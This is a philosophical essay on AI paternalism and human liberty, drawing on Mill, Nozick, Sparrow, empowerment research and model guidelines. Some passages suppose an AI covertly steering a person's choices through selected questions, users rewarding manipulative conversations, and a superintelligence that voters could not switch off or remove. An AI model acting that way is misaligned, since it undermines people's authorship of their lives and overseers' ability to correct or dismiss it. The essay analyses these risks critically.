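Many people, however, are happiest among others like themselves, and choose their friends and neighbours accordingly. An AI might also supply artificial companions of every temperament, though some people would not count them as company. Because people differ, advice that suited each of them would still leave a good deal of variety. More variety for the sake of company would then require somebody to live less well than they could in order to be interesting to others. If the hermit on Ruth's street would be happier married, his neighbours would miss having a hermit, but few would think this a good reason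 for him to stay single.

### Variety without liberty

Creation is the strongest remaining benefit of varied lives under an all-knowing AI, because knowing about a custom doesn't bring it into existence. Company comes second. The AI's knowledge wouldn't reduce it, but it would rarely justify much of a sacrifice. Experience is third. People can only have it for themselves, so it does little for onlookers, and Mill was looking for a benefit to people who did not want liberty themselves. Understanding is the weakest of the four because a good enough teacher could supply most of it. Varied lives would no longer provide discovery, which was the main purpose of Mill's experiments.

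Even creation and company are better reasons for variety than for liberty. The AI could invent a thousand customs and assign some people to each, making Ruth's street as varied as Mill could have wished. It could assign some women to hold Sunday suppers and another resident to live as a hermit. The women might enjoy their suppers just as much, but they wouldn't have started the custom. Anyone who thinks this matters is appealing to authorship, though here it belongs to a group of friends or a whole town. Without that appeal, there is little reason left to prefer free experiments to well-planned ones.

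## Ways to build an AI that leaves people room to choose

An all-knowing AI that simply added the value of choice to its calculations would still overrule people whenever the gain from doing so was large. Philosophers, AI researchers and AI companies have suggested other ways to let people start their own customs and choose their own careers. Some limit what the AI says, some limit what it prevents, and one gives it a different goal.

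### Asking instead of answering

An AI could help people think without telling them what to conclude. Koralus (2025) proposes this in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* as an alternative to nudging, which means presenting a choice in a way that steers people towards one option without removing the others. An employer nudges its staff when it enrols them in a pension scheme unless they opt out. One default like this does little harm to anyone's freedom. Koralus is more worried about AI that frames nearly every decision a person makes, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

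AI can also tailor each nudge to the person, which makes it harder for the public to object. If a woman sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus notes that some researchers find no evidence that ordinary nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for publishing successes. If those researchers are right, we should worry less about nudges in pension forms than about systems that know each user well, and an all-knowing AI is the extreme case.

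Koralus also objects that nudges can weaken a society's ability to learn. Markets and science improve because many people respond separately to what happens to them, with no central authority deciding the answer. A default may be right today and still leave people less able to notice when it stops being right. Employees with guaranteed pensions had little need to plan for retirement, so they were probably less prepared to do it when the guarantees ended. Koralus writes that "the seed corn counts for more than the harvest." Like Hayek's argument, this objection is much weaker against an all-knowing AI, which would change the default as soon as it stopped being right.

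Koralus's account of what makes a judgment a person's own would still apply if the AI knew everything. He thinks people aim, at least weakly, at judgments that would survive an appropriate range of questions, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium. For example, a man in a hurry orders fish from the nearest good restaurant, and would order the same after an hour's thought. If the app shows him what is most popular in his area, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by. A good question, by contrast, moves people toward judgments they would stand by. Someone who thinks that knowledge is just justified true belief may drop the idea when asked about a person who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time, and the new view is their own, whoever asked the question.

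Koralus therefore wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but does not push them towards an answer. The questions would come from communities the user has chosen to join, and the AI would keep the number of questions manageable. He also wants the system to be private enough to protect freedom of thought, secure against tampering, and under user control that no company or government can override. Users should be able to replace parts of the system, let it learn from other people's AIs, and choose among competing AIs and sets of questions.

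This design protects people's faculties more than anything else. Nora would still have to notice what she dreads and work out what she wants, as Humboldt thought a good teacher should let pupils do. The trial in Turkish schools gives the design some support, since the chatbot that gave only hints did students no harm.

However, Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate, and that a tutor's own opinions guide which questions the student explores. An all-knowing AI, unlike a human tutor, can also foresee the student's answers. Suppose there are twelve fair questions about whether Nora should be a doctor or an engineer, and she has the patience for three. The AI can choose among 220 sets of three, and it knows which profession she would settle on after each. If one set would lead her to medicine, the AI can make her a doctor by choosing that set, without stating an opinion or asking an unfair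 question.

Koralus has part of an answer. His AI aims to lead Nora only to conclusions she would still hold after the other nine questions. If she would choose medicine after all twelve, whatever their order, the AI merely gets her there sooner. But if she could end up choosing either profession, depending on which questions came first, the AI decides her career by choosing the questions. It could avoid this by drawing them at random, or by showing her the whole list and letting her pick.

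Even if the AI showed Nora the list, she would still know that it has the answer. People put up with a human tutor's questions partly because the tutor doesn't know what they should do either. If the AI keeps asking questions when Nora wants to be told, it is withholding the answer from her, but if it tells her, she may never bother with the questions.

### Preventing only disasters

The AI could instead say whatever it likes but let people make ordinary mistakes, stepping in only to stop disasters from which they could never recover. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made much of the case for this in a series of essays about what a good future would be like to live in. One of them, *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009), describes two ways in which a much stronger helper can weaken people. Its help may be so thorough that results no longer depend on what people choose, or so reliable that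 people stop trying.

Yudkowsky uses money to illustrate how a person's outcome can stop depending on what they do. An AI foresees that someone will earn $999,750 and wants them to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250. Although the gift is small, the AI would have given them the whole million if they had stayed in bed. A different AI gives the person $1,000,000 whatever they do and lets them keep what they earn on top.

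| | Total if the person works | Total if the person does nothing | Difference the work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| AI tops up the total to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI gives $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The AI that gives 4,000 times as much interferes less, because every dollar the person earns still makes them a dollar richer. But if it had given the million to bring the total to exactly $1,999,750, the work would again have made no difference, even though the AI's action would have been the same. Yudkowsky accepts that people may therefore reasonably care how an AI reaches its decisions as well as what it does. One reader, commenting on *Free to Optimize*, puts the point more simply as a question of what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. Someone is the author of their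 life only if different choices would have led to a different life.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI improve the rules people live under and then leave individuals alone. Predictable rules let people plan, which is partly why courts follow precedent. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it makes no exceptions. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that penalties should be more in proportion to mistakes. Someone who touched a hot stove would still get a blister, but nobody would spend their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds. His *Serious Stories* (2009) imagines a world with "no broken people", though there would still be broken legs and even broken hearts.

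Under rules like these, the gambler could still lose his savings, but the law might stop anyone from taking his only home. The design protects authorship well because what happens to people still depends on what they do, and it leaves enough obstacles for them to develop their faculties. It should also encourage experiments in living, since pioneers like Ruth would lose less if they failed.

Deciding what counts as a disaster is much harder. Having a child is about as irreversible as anything a person can do, but the AI should not prevent it. So the AI must judge which irreversible choices are bad enough to prevent, as any guardian does. Some disasters also happen slowly. No single cigarette kills a smoker, so an AI that steps in only before a fatal choice would never stop anyone from smoking. If it counts cumulative harm instead, it will soon be counting the harm from Nora's breakfasts too.

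Yudkowsky's worry about reliable help applies to this design too. Another reader replied that they would lose all motivation to work if they knew someone had made the rules easier. That is probably too pessimistic, since most people with house insurance still lock their doors. The AI might keep people motivated by hiding the safety net, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to control their lives, not just to believe that they do.

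An all-knowing AI also knows how every person's life would go under any rules it chooses, so in choosing the rules it might seem to choose the lives as well. Having the same rules for everyone helps, because a few laws shared by billions of people give the AI very little room to arrange any one life. Its makers could also have it compare rules only by their general effects and disregard what it knows about individuals, as a jury disregards evidence the judge has ruled out.

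Yudkowsky would not build this restraint into an AI directly. His *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. But he thinks programmers should not impose their personal values on an AI, including the value they place on restraint. It should act instead on what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. If humanity turned out to want a guardian that overrides people's choices for their own good, his AI would presumably do so. The economist Robin Hanson replied that preferring this procedure is still an indirect way of imposing the builder's own preference. That seems right, so builders can't avoid deciding how much freedom matters by asking the AI to find out.

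### Communities with a right to leave

People want different amounts of protection, and they need not all live under the same rules. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a framework in which anyone may start a community and invite others to join, but nobody has to join or stay.

He begins with a thought experiment. You imagine a world, with any inhabitants you like, and it comes into existence. Its inhabitants can do the same, and can leave for the worlds they imagine. If you imagine a world in which everybody serves you, they will all leave. A world lasts only if its inhabitants can't imagine another they would rather live in and where they could stay.

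Communities under Nozick's framework could be as strict as their members liked. A commune could ban private property, and a monastery could ban television, so long as neither forced anyone to take part. Nozick argues that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone. He also argues that nobody could design the best communities in advance, so it is better to try many and let people abandon the failures. The second argument is another that relies on human ignorance, so it fails for an all-knowing AI, which could design the best communities in advance. The first still holds, but it supports having many communities without showing that people should be free to choose among them.

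In this design, the AI would let communities govern themselves while protecting each member's freedom to leave. It would tell members what life is like elsewhere, pay their moving costs, and stop anyone from forcing them to stay. It would also make sure that children heard about other ways of living, which Nozick recognised as a difficulty for his framework. The design protects varied lives better than the others do, and it lets people shape their customs as well as their careers, as Ruth and her friends could do by starting a village.

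An AI whose only job is to keep exits open does much less for people's faculties, because a community may hand every decision to an AI if its members agree. Someone who has lived contentedly in such a community for thirty years may be allowed to leave but no longer able to cope anywhere else. Nozick thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. The AI could hardly enforce such a contract while keeping exits open, so this design needs Mill's exception for such contracts, and probably also a requirement that people keep the skills they would need to leave.

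The AI can pay for a woman's move, but it can't bring her sisters or childhood friends along if they would rather stay. And since the people who leave a community are often those who dislike its customs, those who remain may become more alike. Villages could differ greatly from one another but have very little variety within them, and Ruth's neighbours might no longer live across the street from anyone who does things differently.

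Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest something similar for AI systems. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they write in their own names. They argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They want communities to write their own rules for how a shared model behaves, with members free to copy the rules, change them and go their own way ("fork and exit"). Parents might buy a set of rules for home schooling from an educational charity. Leaving would be much easier than in Nozick's framework because nobody would have to move house. But people who can easily change their AI's values may do so whenever they get an unwelcome answer.

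### Maximising people's power over their future

An AI could also try to increase what people are able to bring about, without deciding what they should want. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment. A person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that their actions can carry about the state of the world at some later time. If *s* is the person's present situation, *x* an action and *y* a later state, then

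Emp(*s*) = max over *p*(*x*) of Σ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) / *p*(*y* | *s*) ]

The sum runs over all actions and later states. It measures, in bits, how much an observer who saw only the later state could learn about what the person had done. The maximum is the largest value this sum can take under any mixture of actions. If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. The next example calculates empowerment for Nora when she applies for a job.

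| Nora's situation | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Four jobs, and she gets whichever she applies for | 2 |
| The AI closes two of the four | 1 |
| Two jobs, with a one-in-ten chance of getting the other one | 0.53 |
| Four jobs, but a lottery decides which she gets | 0 |
| Four application forms for the same job | 0 |

Counting options isn't enough, because in each of the last two rows Nora has four forms to choose from but her choice makes no difference. We can also measure empowerment in Yudkowsky's example. If a person can either work or do nothing, the AI that tops up their money leaves them with 0 bits of power over how rich they are, while the one that gives them a million whatever they do leaves them with 1 bit.

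Yuqing Du and colleagues applied the idea to AI assistants in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Most assistants try to infer a person's goal, and do badly when they infer the wrong one or when the goal is not among those they consider. An assistant that gives people more control over their surroundings doesn't need to know the goal. Du and colleagues showed that this worked better in simulations where the goal was unclear. They also tested it with people steering a simulated spacecraft, replacing the full calculation with a substitute that needed less computation.

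*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to train a coding assistant. The assistant writes the code that it can easily predict from what the programmer has already written, and stops when the next step becomes hard to predict, because the programmer probably has a real decision to make there. Eighteen people tried it and preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This division of labour is attractive, and something like it might have helped Shen and Tamkin's programmers. But an all-knowing AI can predict every line a programmer will write, so by this rule it would never stop. Its makers would have to design it to stop where an ordinary observer would be unsure what comes next.

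Giving one person more power can leave another with less. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner put an assistant into simple simulated worlds with more than one person, and found that increasing one person's empowerment could greatly reduce someone else's. Having the assistant maximise their joint empowerment helped, though the person it was there to serve did somewhat worse. Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead propose a measure of everyone's long-term power that gives extra weight to people who have little and allows for people not always acting rationally.

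None of this protects people's faculties, because empowerment measures what Nora could do, not how she decides. She has 2 bits of empowerment whether she spends a year weighing the four jobs, tosses a coin twice, or applies for the one the AI recommends. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a better test for this purpose, which is to judge an AI partly by whether the people it helps learn to do the task without it.

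Empowerment also gives every difference equal weight. Letting Nora paint her door any of 1,024 colours would give her 10 bits, while a choice between two professions would give her only 1. And an AI that wanted to keep her empowerment high would prefer that she never commit to anything, because people give up options when they marry, have children or train for seven years as a surgeon. Most people want options so that they can eventually take one, which makes empowerment better as a warning sign than as a goal. A sharp fall that Nora didn't choose would be a good reason to look at what the AI had been doing.

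### Written instructions for today's models

AI companies already give their models written guidance on how much to let users decide for themselves. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic mostly gives reasons instead of rules. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally give their autonomy more weight than their welfare. Anthropic accepts that people may depend on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid making people's views more alike.

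OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models to speak up when a conversation seems to be working against the user's wider goals, then leave the decision to the user. It forbids them to steer people in pursuit of an agenda, including through selective emphasis, so it would rule out choosing Nora's three questions to get a particular answer. It also tells them not to encourage emotional reliance that cuts users off from other people. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world about its models' behaviour and changed some parts of the document that respondents disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky.

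Both documents are close to Mill's rule that others may advise but not compel, and between them they mention authorship, faculties and variety. But Anthropic's test for dependence, which is whether people would endorse it on reflection, would do little to protect people's faculties from an all-knowing AI. People who reflect on whether to rely on Claude have to consider that it makes mistakes. If it never made any, many would endorse relying on it for everything.

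Laukkonen and colleagues want models to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They would have a model sometimes resist what a user wants now for the sake of the user's stated long-term goals. They call this consented guidance when the user has asked for it, as when a man tells his AI not to let him shop online after midnight, and they contrast it with imposing goals on people. They also ask when an AI might resist someone's wishes for the sake of flourishing that is merely implied, but leave the question open. An AI that infers a goal from someone's behaviour does not have their consent, however accurate the inference, so the disagreement between the guardian and Mill remains unresolved on this point.

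To offer more variety, a model could set out all the defensible answers to a disputed question, or let users choose which outlook it answers from. Models do neither by default. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research showing that models over-represent the opinions of Western, liberal and educated people, and that the training meant to make models behave well can also make their answers less varied.

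Written instructions are useful only if models follow them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests how far AI assistants support human agency, using language models to write the users' messages and grade the replies. Its tests include whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, and avoids manipulating the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently better.

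*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people asked about relationships and how to live. Some users had Claude write entire messages to people close to them and appeared to send these word for word. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations where these risks were greater.

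Both studies used models from before the January constitution, so newer models may behave differently. The ratings are a more lasting concern, because a company that trains its models to please users will be training them to go against its own instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues add that most tests of whether AI supports flourishing consist of a single question and answer. Finding out whether an AI helps people develop their own abilities or makes them dependent on it would require following the same people for much longer.

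### One bad career choice

Tom, a 36-year-old physiotherapist, wants to leave his hospital and spend his £40,000 savings on opening a café. An all-knowing AI knows that the café will close after eighteen months and that he will return to physiotherapy poorer and rather tired. Even after it counts what he will learn and the value of deciding for himself, he comes out slightly worse off than if he had stayed. Under the overruling rule, the AI would stop him. The five designs treat him differently.

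| Design | What the AI does about the café | Main weakness in Tom's case |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Asks how many coffees he must sell to pay the rent | Its choice of questions may settle the matter |
| Preventing only disasters | Lets him open it, under laws that protect his home | He loses £40,000 that a warning might have saved |
| Keeping exits open | Leaves it to his community, and helps him move if it forbids cafés | He may have to leave his friends to open one |
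| Maximising empowerment | Arranges for the hospital to hold his job for two years | It would rather he never committed himself to anything |
| Written instructions | Tells him its concerns, then helps with the business plan | It may tell him what he wants to hear |

Only a strict community would stop Tom, and even then he could go elsewhere. So all the designs avoid the most obvious kind of paternalism, though it's a separate question whether a freedom the AI could take back is really his. The design that prevents only disasters suits his case best, because he can recover from the mistake, what happens to him will follow from what he does, and the AI doesn't have to manage his thinking. Holding his job open would be a sensible addition, since it would make recovery easier while leaving the choice to him.

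The designs differ more in what Tom knows when he signs the lease for his café. If the AI tells him that the café will close in eighteen months, he will almost certainly not open it, even though nobody has forced him. An AI that volunteered such forecasts to everyone would prevent most ordinary mistakes, and people would lose most of the practice they get from making them. So how readily an AI volunteers what it knows may affect people's faculties more than whether it ever uses force.

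The best compromise is probably for the AI to warn people of disasters without being asked, but to forecast ordinary failures only when they ask. That respects both Tom's wish to know and his wish not to. But it works only if he can resist asking, and some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI even when told not to.

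## Whether freedom that an AI grants is enough

Most of the designs let Tom open his café, but in all of them an AI far more capable than he is might later change its mind. Mill considered a human ruler of this kind in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He describes how passive a people becomes under an all-seeing despot, then imagines a despot who holds his power in reserve and lets people act as if they governed themselves. The press is free, towns run their own affairs, and elected councils advise the despot, though he keeps the power to tax and make law. Mill grants that this would remove "a considerable part of the evils" of despotism, because people could again take part in public life and form their own opinions about it.

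Mill doubts that such an arrangement could last. Sooner or later most people will oppose something the despot wants. He must then give way and become a constitutional king, crush the opposition, or begin a long quarrel with his people that he will eventually lose. However much liberty the people enjoy in the meantime, they "could never forget that they held it on sufferance", because he could take it back at any moment.

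Mill's prediction that the despot will lose depends on the people being stronger than he is. A king needs soldiers and tax collectors, who may change sides. A superintelligence might need neither, and it could foresee which decisions would turn a majority against it. An arrangement that Mill thought unstable could therefore become permanent, so it matters a good deal whether it is bad in itself to be free only because a ruler allows it.

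### Sparrow's argument

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that freedom granted by an AI is not enough. He starts with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people conclude that we had better make AI friendly, but Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets.

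He relies on the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, people are free only if nobody dominates them, and someone can dominate them without interfering. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax in a well-run democracy interferes with people but doesn't dominate them, since they can contest it and vote the government out. A rider who lets a horse wander where it likes still dominates it, because he can pull on the reins whenever he chooses.

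Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets Sparrow's argument out in numbered premises, which come to this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices, and so would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

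The obvious objection to the third step is that a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so was in our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify their actions in terms people accept, and people can stop them if they fail. Citizens' final check on a government is that they can overthrow it, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. An AI that merely carried out our decisions would have the same power over us, because it could stop obeying at any time.

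Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have a reason to please it, as dogs please their owners, in case its attitude to them changed.

People living under a benevolent AI couldn't see its motives. They could judge it only by its record of good behaviour, and a patient AI with bad intentions could produce the same record. A sensible person might therefore watch what they said, even if the AI was perfectly benevolent and would never turn on anyone, whether or not they flattered it.

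### Luck's reply

Luck points out that the same argument would show that we shouldn't want God to exist. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anything we do, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Some people will accept the conclusion about God instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for one, wrote that he hoped there was no God. Luck prefers to revise the first premise. He thinks we should want to be optimally free, that is, as free as we can be while leaving room for someone who would interfere only when it was right.

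To support this, he compares two futures in which humanity has grown decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against our interests, and we destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, which is plainly better, the AI can act against our interests and stops us.

This is convincing for the people in Luck's example, but they are about to kill others, and Mill's principle already permits force to prevent harm to others. The example doesn't justify giving an AI power over Tom, whose café will mostly hurt Tom himself. An AI that could prevent massacres and had no say over cafés would be enough to handle Luck's case. However, an AI strong enough to stop an interstellar war could easily close a café, and only its own restraint or a limit in its design would prevent that.

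### What an unused power damages

An AI's unused power over people harms their faculties least. If the AI leaves Nora to choose her profession and doesn't volunteer the answer, she gets as much practice at choosing as she would without it. Mill's concession about the despot suggests this. The exception is a person who becomes careless because they expect the AI to step in. Variety in how people live is also fairly safe, provided people don't avoid unusual ways of living because they fear what the AI will think of them.

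Authorship depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, as in the case of the AI that topped up people's earnings. Suppose Nora chooses engineering and no AI interferes.

| The AI | If she had chosen medicine | Is she the author of her career? | Does the AI dominate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no power over careers | She becomes a doctor | Yes | No |
| Has the power but would not use it | She becomes a doctor | Yes | Yes |
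| Has the power and would have used it | The AI stops her | Only in part | Yes |

In the last row, Nora's choice looks free, but medicine was never open to her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for an act even if a bystander would have made them do it had they chosen otherwise. If he was right, Nora deserves some credit for choosing engineering. But she decided very little if the AI would have turned her back from every other profession.

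In the middle row, Nora's career follows from her choices exactly as it does in the first. Sparrow would still call her unfree because she lacks independence. Raz made independence a condition of authorship, but he was concerned with coercion and manipulation, and an unused power neither coerces nor manipulates anyone. If such a power is still bad for Nora, it must be because her standing matters apart from her faculties, her authorship and what anyone can learn from her life. That reason is much closer to the rights against paternalism that Mill promised not to rely on.

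Mill could recover some of it by appealing to security, which he calls "the most vital of all interests" in *Utilitarianism*. People who aren't sure they will keep their freedom worry and plan badly. But this counts against the AI only while people doubt it. If Nora trusts it completely, and is right to, she already has that security.

### Rousseau's tutor

An AI could also control people who believe they are free. In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau advises a tutor to let his pupil always believe he is in charge, while the tutor really is. The tutor controls everything around the boy, so that the boy does only what he wants, but wants to do only what the tutor wants him to do. Rousseau thinks subjection is most complete when it keeps "the appearance of liberty".

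He describes a spoilt boy who demanded a walk whenever his tutor was busy. One day the tutor refused to come, and the boy announced that he would go alone. The tutor calmly let him, but had already told the footman to stay behind, arranged for people in the street to make unwelcome remarks, and asked a friend to follow at a distance. The boy came home much easier to manage, and had no idea that anyone had planned his walk.

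Rousseau meant this method to strengthen a pupil's judgment. He says a boy whose teacher always gives orders stops thinking, because the teacher thinks for him, whereas Emile has to notice things and work out what will follow. So hidden control may be quite good for a person's faculties, but it is bad for authorship, because Emile makes the decisions his tutor selected.

Rousseau wanted the tutor to foresee every step his pupil took, and an all-knowing AI would do so automatically. Foresight alone is not control, but if the AI picked Nora's questions to lead her to medicine, it would be treating her as the tutor treated his pupil.

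One way to tell the difference is to ask whether an arrangement would still work if everyone knew about it. The boy's walk would have taught him something quite different if he had known the neighbours were acting. An AI that published its rules and reasons couldn't use tricks like that. This test isn't enough for an all-knowing AI, though, because the AI could foresee how people would react to the disclosure and choose an arrangement that steered them anyway. Its makers would also have to stop it from using what it knows about each person when it sets the conditions they live under.

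Nora would have trouble finding out whether they had succeeded. Life under a restrained AI and life under a perfect tutor could feel the same to her, and she could have the same reasons for thinking that nobody was steering her. She would have to rely on other people to inspect how the AI worked, which is hard when the system is far cleverer than they are.

### Choices when rescue is always available

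Even if nobody is steering people's choices, those choices may seem hollow when people know that a guardian will rescue them from anything serious.

Bernard Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, gives a reason not to mind. He defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she uses a club because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits thinks games would be central to any Utopia, and *Utopia and the meaning of life* concludes that people should look for challenges worth overcoming for their own sake, whatever else they achieve by it. If he is right, an AI that met every need would still leave people plenty to do.

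Suits also presented the opposing view. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopians who decide that a life spent on games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those produced by computers, and eventually they ban the computers.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which machines can do almost everything better than people can, including improving people. Hammerton's (2024) review gives the example of tiny robots that exercise a sleeping person's body. Bostrom suggests that AI could design challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. He admits that on one leading theory, Thaddeus Metz's, lives there would lack part of what makes a life meaningful, because people would no longer produce anything of value, but he replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good. That may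 be enough for a meaningful life, but it does little for individuality, because a person can appreciate many things without deciding anything.

People can give one another's efforts stakes by caring about the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a scheme in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to somebody. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about is more natural. A child's drawing for their parents, which The Independent mentions as an exception to the superiority of machines, matters to the parents without anyone having to invent a reason.

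Knowing the result of an attempt in advance may do more damage than being rescued when it fails. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary computer that predicts exactly how much a weightlifter will be able to lift in two years from their genes and training. The gold medal would go to whichever of a few gifted people missed the fewest sessions. An all-knowing AI could similarly predict how a café will do, which is another reason for it to withhold its forecast until someone asks.

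Rescue itself still leaves people many ways to fail. A climber the AI catches mid-fall still hasn't reached the summit. Tom's café can still close, Ruth's friends can still fall out with her, and a man can still propose and be turned down. The AI mainly removes the risk of death and ruin, and few people choose a career or a husband because of that risk.

Some people want danger, and Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no help would come. Astral Codex Ten discusses what should happen if a climber in such a zone falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. Perhaps climbers could agree on a safe word, and perhaps the law should let them choose not to have one. Either way, the climber's risk depends on the AI's permission, because the AI could save him and is only staying away because it promised to.

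### Permission that people could withdraw

People might accept a guardian they had chosen and could dismiss. Mill allows that a free nation in extreme need may give someone absolute power for a time. He excuses this only if the dictator uses all of that power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free, as he thought Solon did in Athens and Pittacus in Mytilene.

Suppose a country votes to let an AI stop people from gambling away their homes. The power lapses after ten years unless the voters renew it. This is an improvement on Mill's despot, who never asked for anyone's consent. Someone who votes for the AI because she doesn't trust herself with gambling has consented to being stopped.

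Her neighbour, who voted against it, has given no such consent, and neither have the children who grow up under it. Mill wrote *On Liberty* partly to protect people from majorities, so a vote would not have satisfied him.

Voters also probably could not take power back from an AI far more capable than they are. If they vote no, a stronger AI will give up power only if it agrees to. If it is allowed to campaign, it will know what to tell each voter. And if it has run the banks for thirty years, there may be nobody left who can run them, and removing it would then be a disaster even if it did not resist. To keep the choice open, a country would have to bar the AI from campaigning, keep training people to do its work, and keep control of the machines it runs on.

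These precautions can be worth taking even though none is certain to work. Luck notes that Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. An AI dominates people less when its power covers only one kind of disaster and expires by default, and engineers have some chance of switching it off, than when its power is unlimited and has no end date.

### Parents and constitutions

Someone else always sets the conditions in which people choose, starting with their parents. Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that parents cannot help dominating their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks parents should look for the least dominating way to raise children. An AI could adopt the same aim. But relatives and courts can stop a bad parent, whereas nobody could stop a superintelligence, and people would never outgrow it.

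A constitution is a better comparison. Nobody alive today voted for the original US Constitution, yet it limits what every American can do. But a document can't decide to treat someone differently, and people of ordinary ability interpret and amend it. An AI would be more like a constitution if it could never depart from the rules its makers gave it.

Sparrow says that to preserve our freedom, a friendly AI would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that the machine's fixed idea of our interests would drift away from ours. Luck has a good answer to the first doubt. He points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. The fear of drift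 doesn't apply to an AI that always knows what is good for us. The practical doubt about whether anyone could impose the limits remains.

Even if engineers could build an AI that could never act against Tom's interests, it could still close his café if closing it were in his interests. To make Tom secure, they would have to make the AI unable to overrule his decisions about his own life, including the bad ones. That limit would protect him the way a law binding a guardian would, so he would depend less on the AI's good intentions.

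### A ruler that makes itself unnecessary

A ruler might also use its power to prepare people to do without a ruler. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), find a detailed plan for this in Mill's writings on peoples he thought unready for self-government. They argue that the plan is coherent, but they do not defend colonial rule.

The despot first teaches obedience and steady work. Next he replaces his personal commands with general laws, which leave people to manage the details of their own lives. Chiu and Taylor suggest that Mill's best model for this stage is the peasant who farms for a fixed rent and keeps whatever else he grows. This peasant has many things to worry about and gains by handling them well, so he becomes shrewd, careful and self-controlled. The despot then encourages people to resist local tyrants and think about the interests of the whole country,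 and he calls their representatives into council. Eventually they can govern themselves and no longer need him.

Chiu and Taylor find that Mill never explains why a despot would want to do this. He hints that competition between rulers might push them to, and he puts a lot of trust in disinterested officials like those of the East India Company. His own account of India does little to support that trust. British officials mistook hereditary rent collectors in Bengal for landowners and made them landlords, which was a disaster for the peasants. The British also protected Indian princes from rebellion, and Mill says many of them then became oppressive or useless, because the fear of revolt had been one of the few checks on them.

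An all-knowing, benevolent AI would not mistake a rent collector for a landlord, and it would gain nothing by staying. It could leave once people managed their own affairs tolerably well. It wouldn't have to wait until they were as capable as itself, just as parents don't wait until their children know everything they know.

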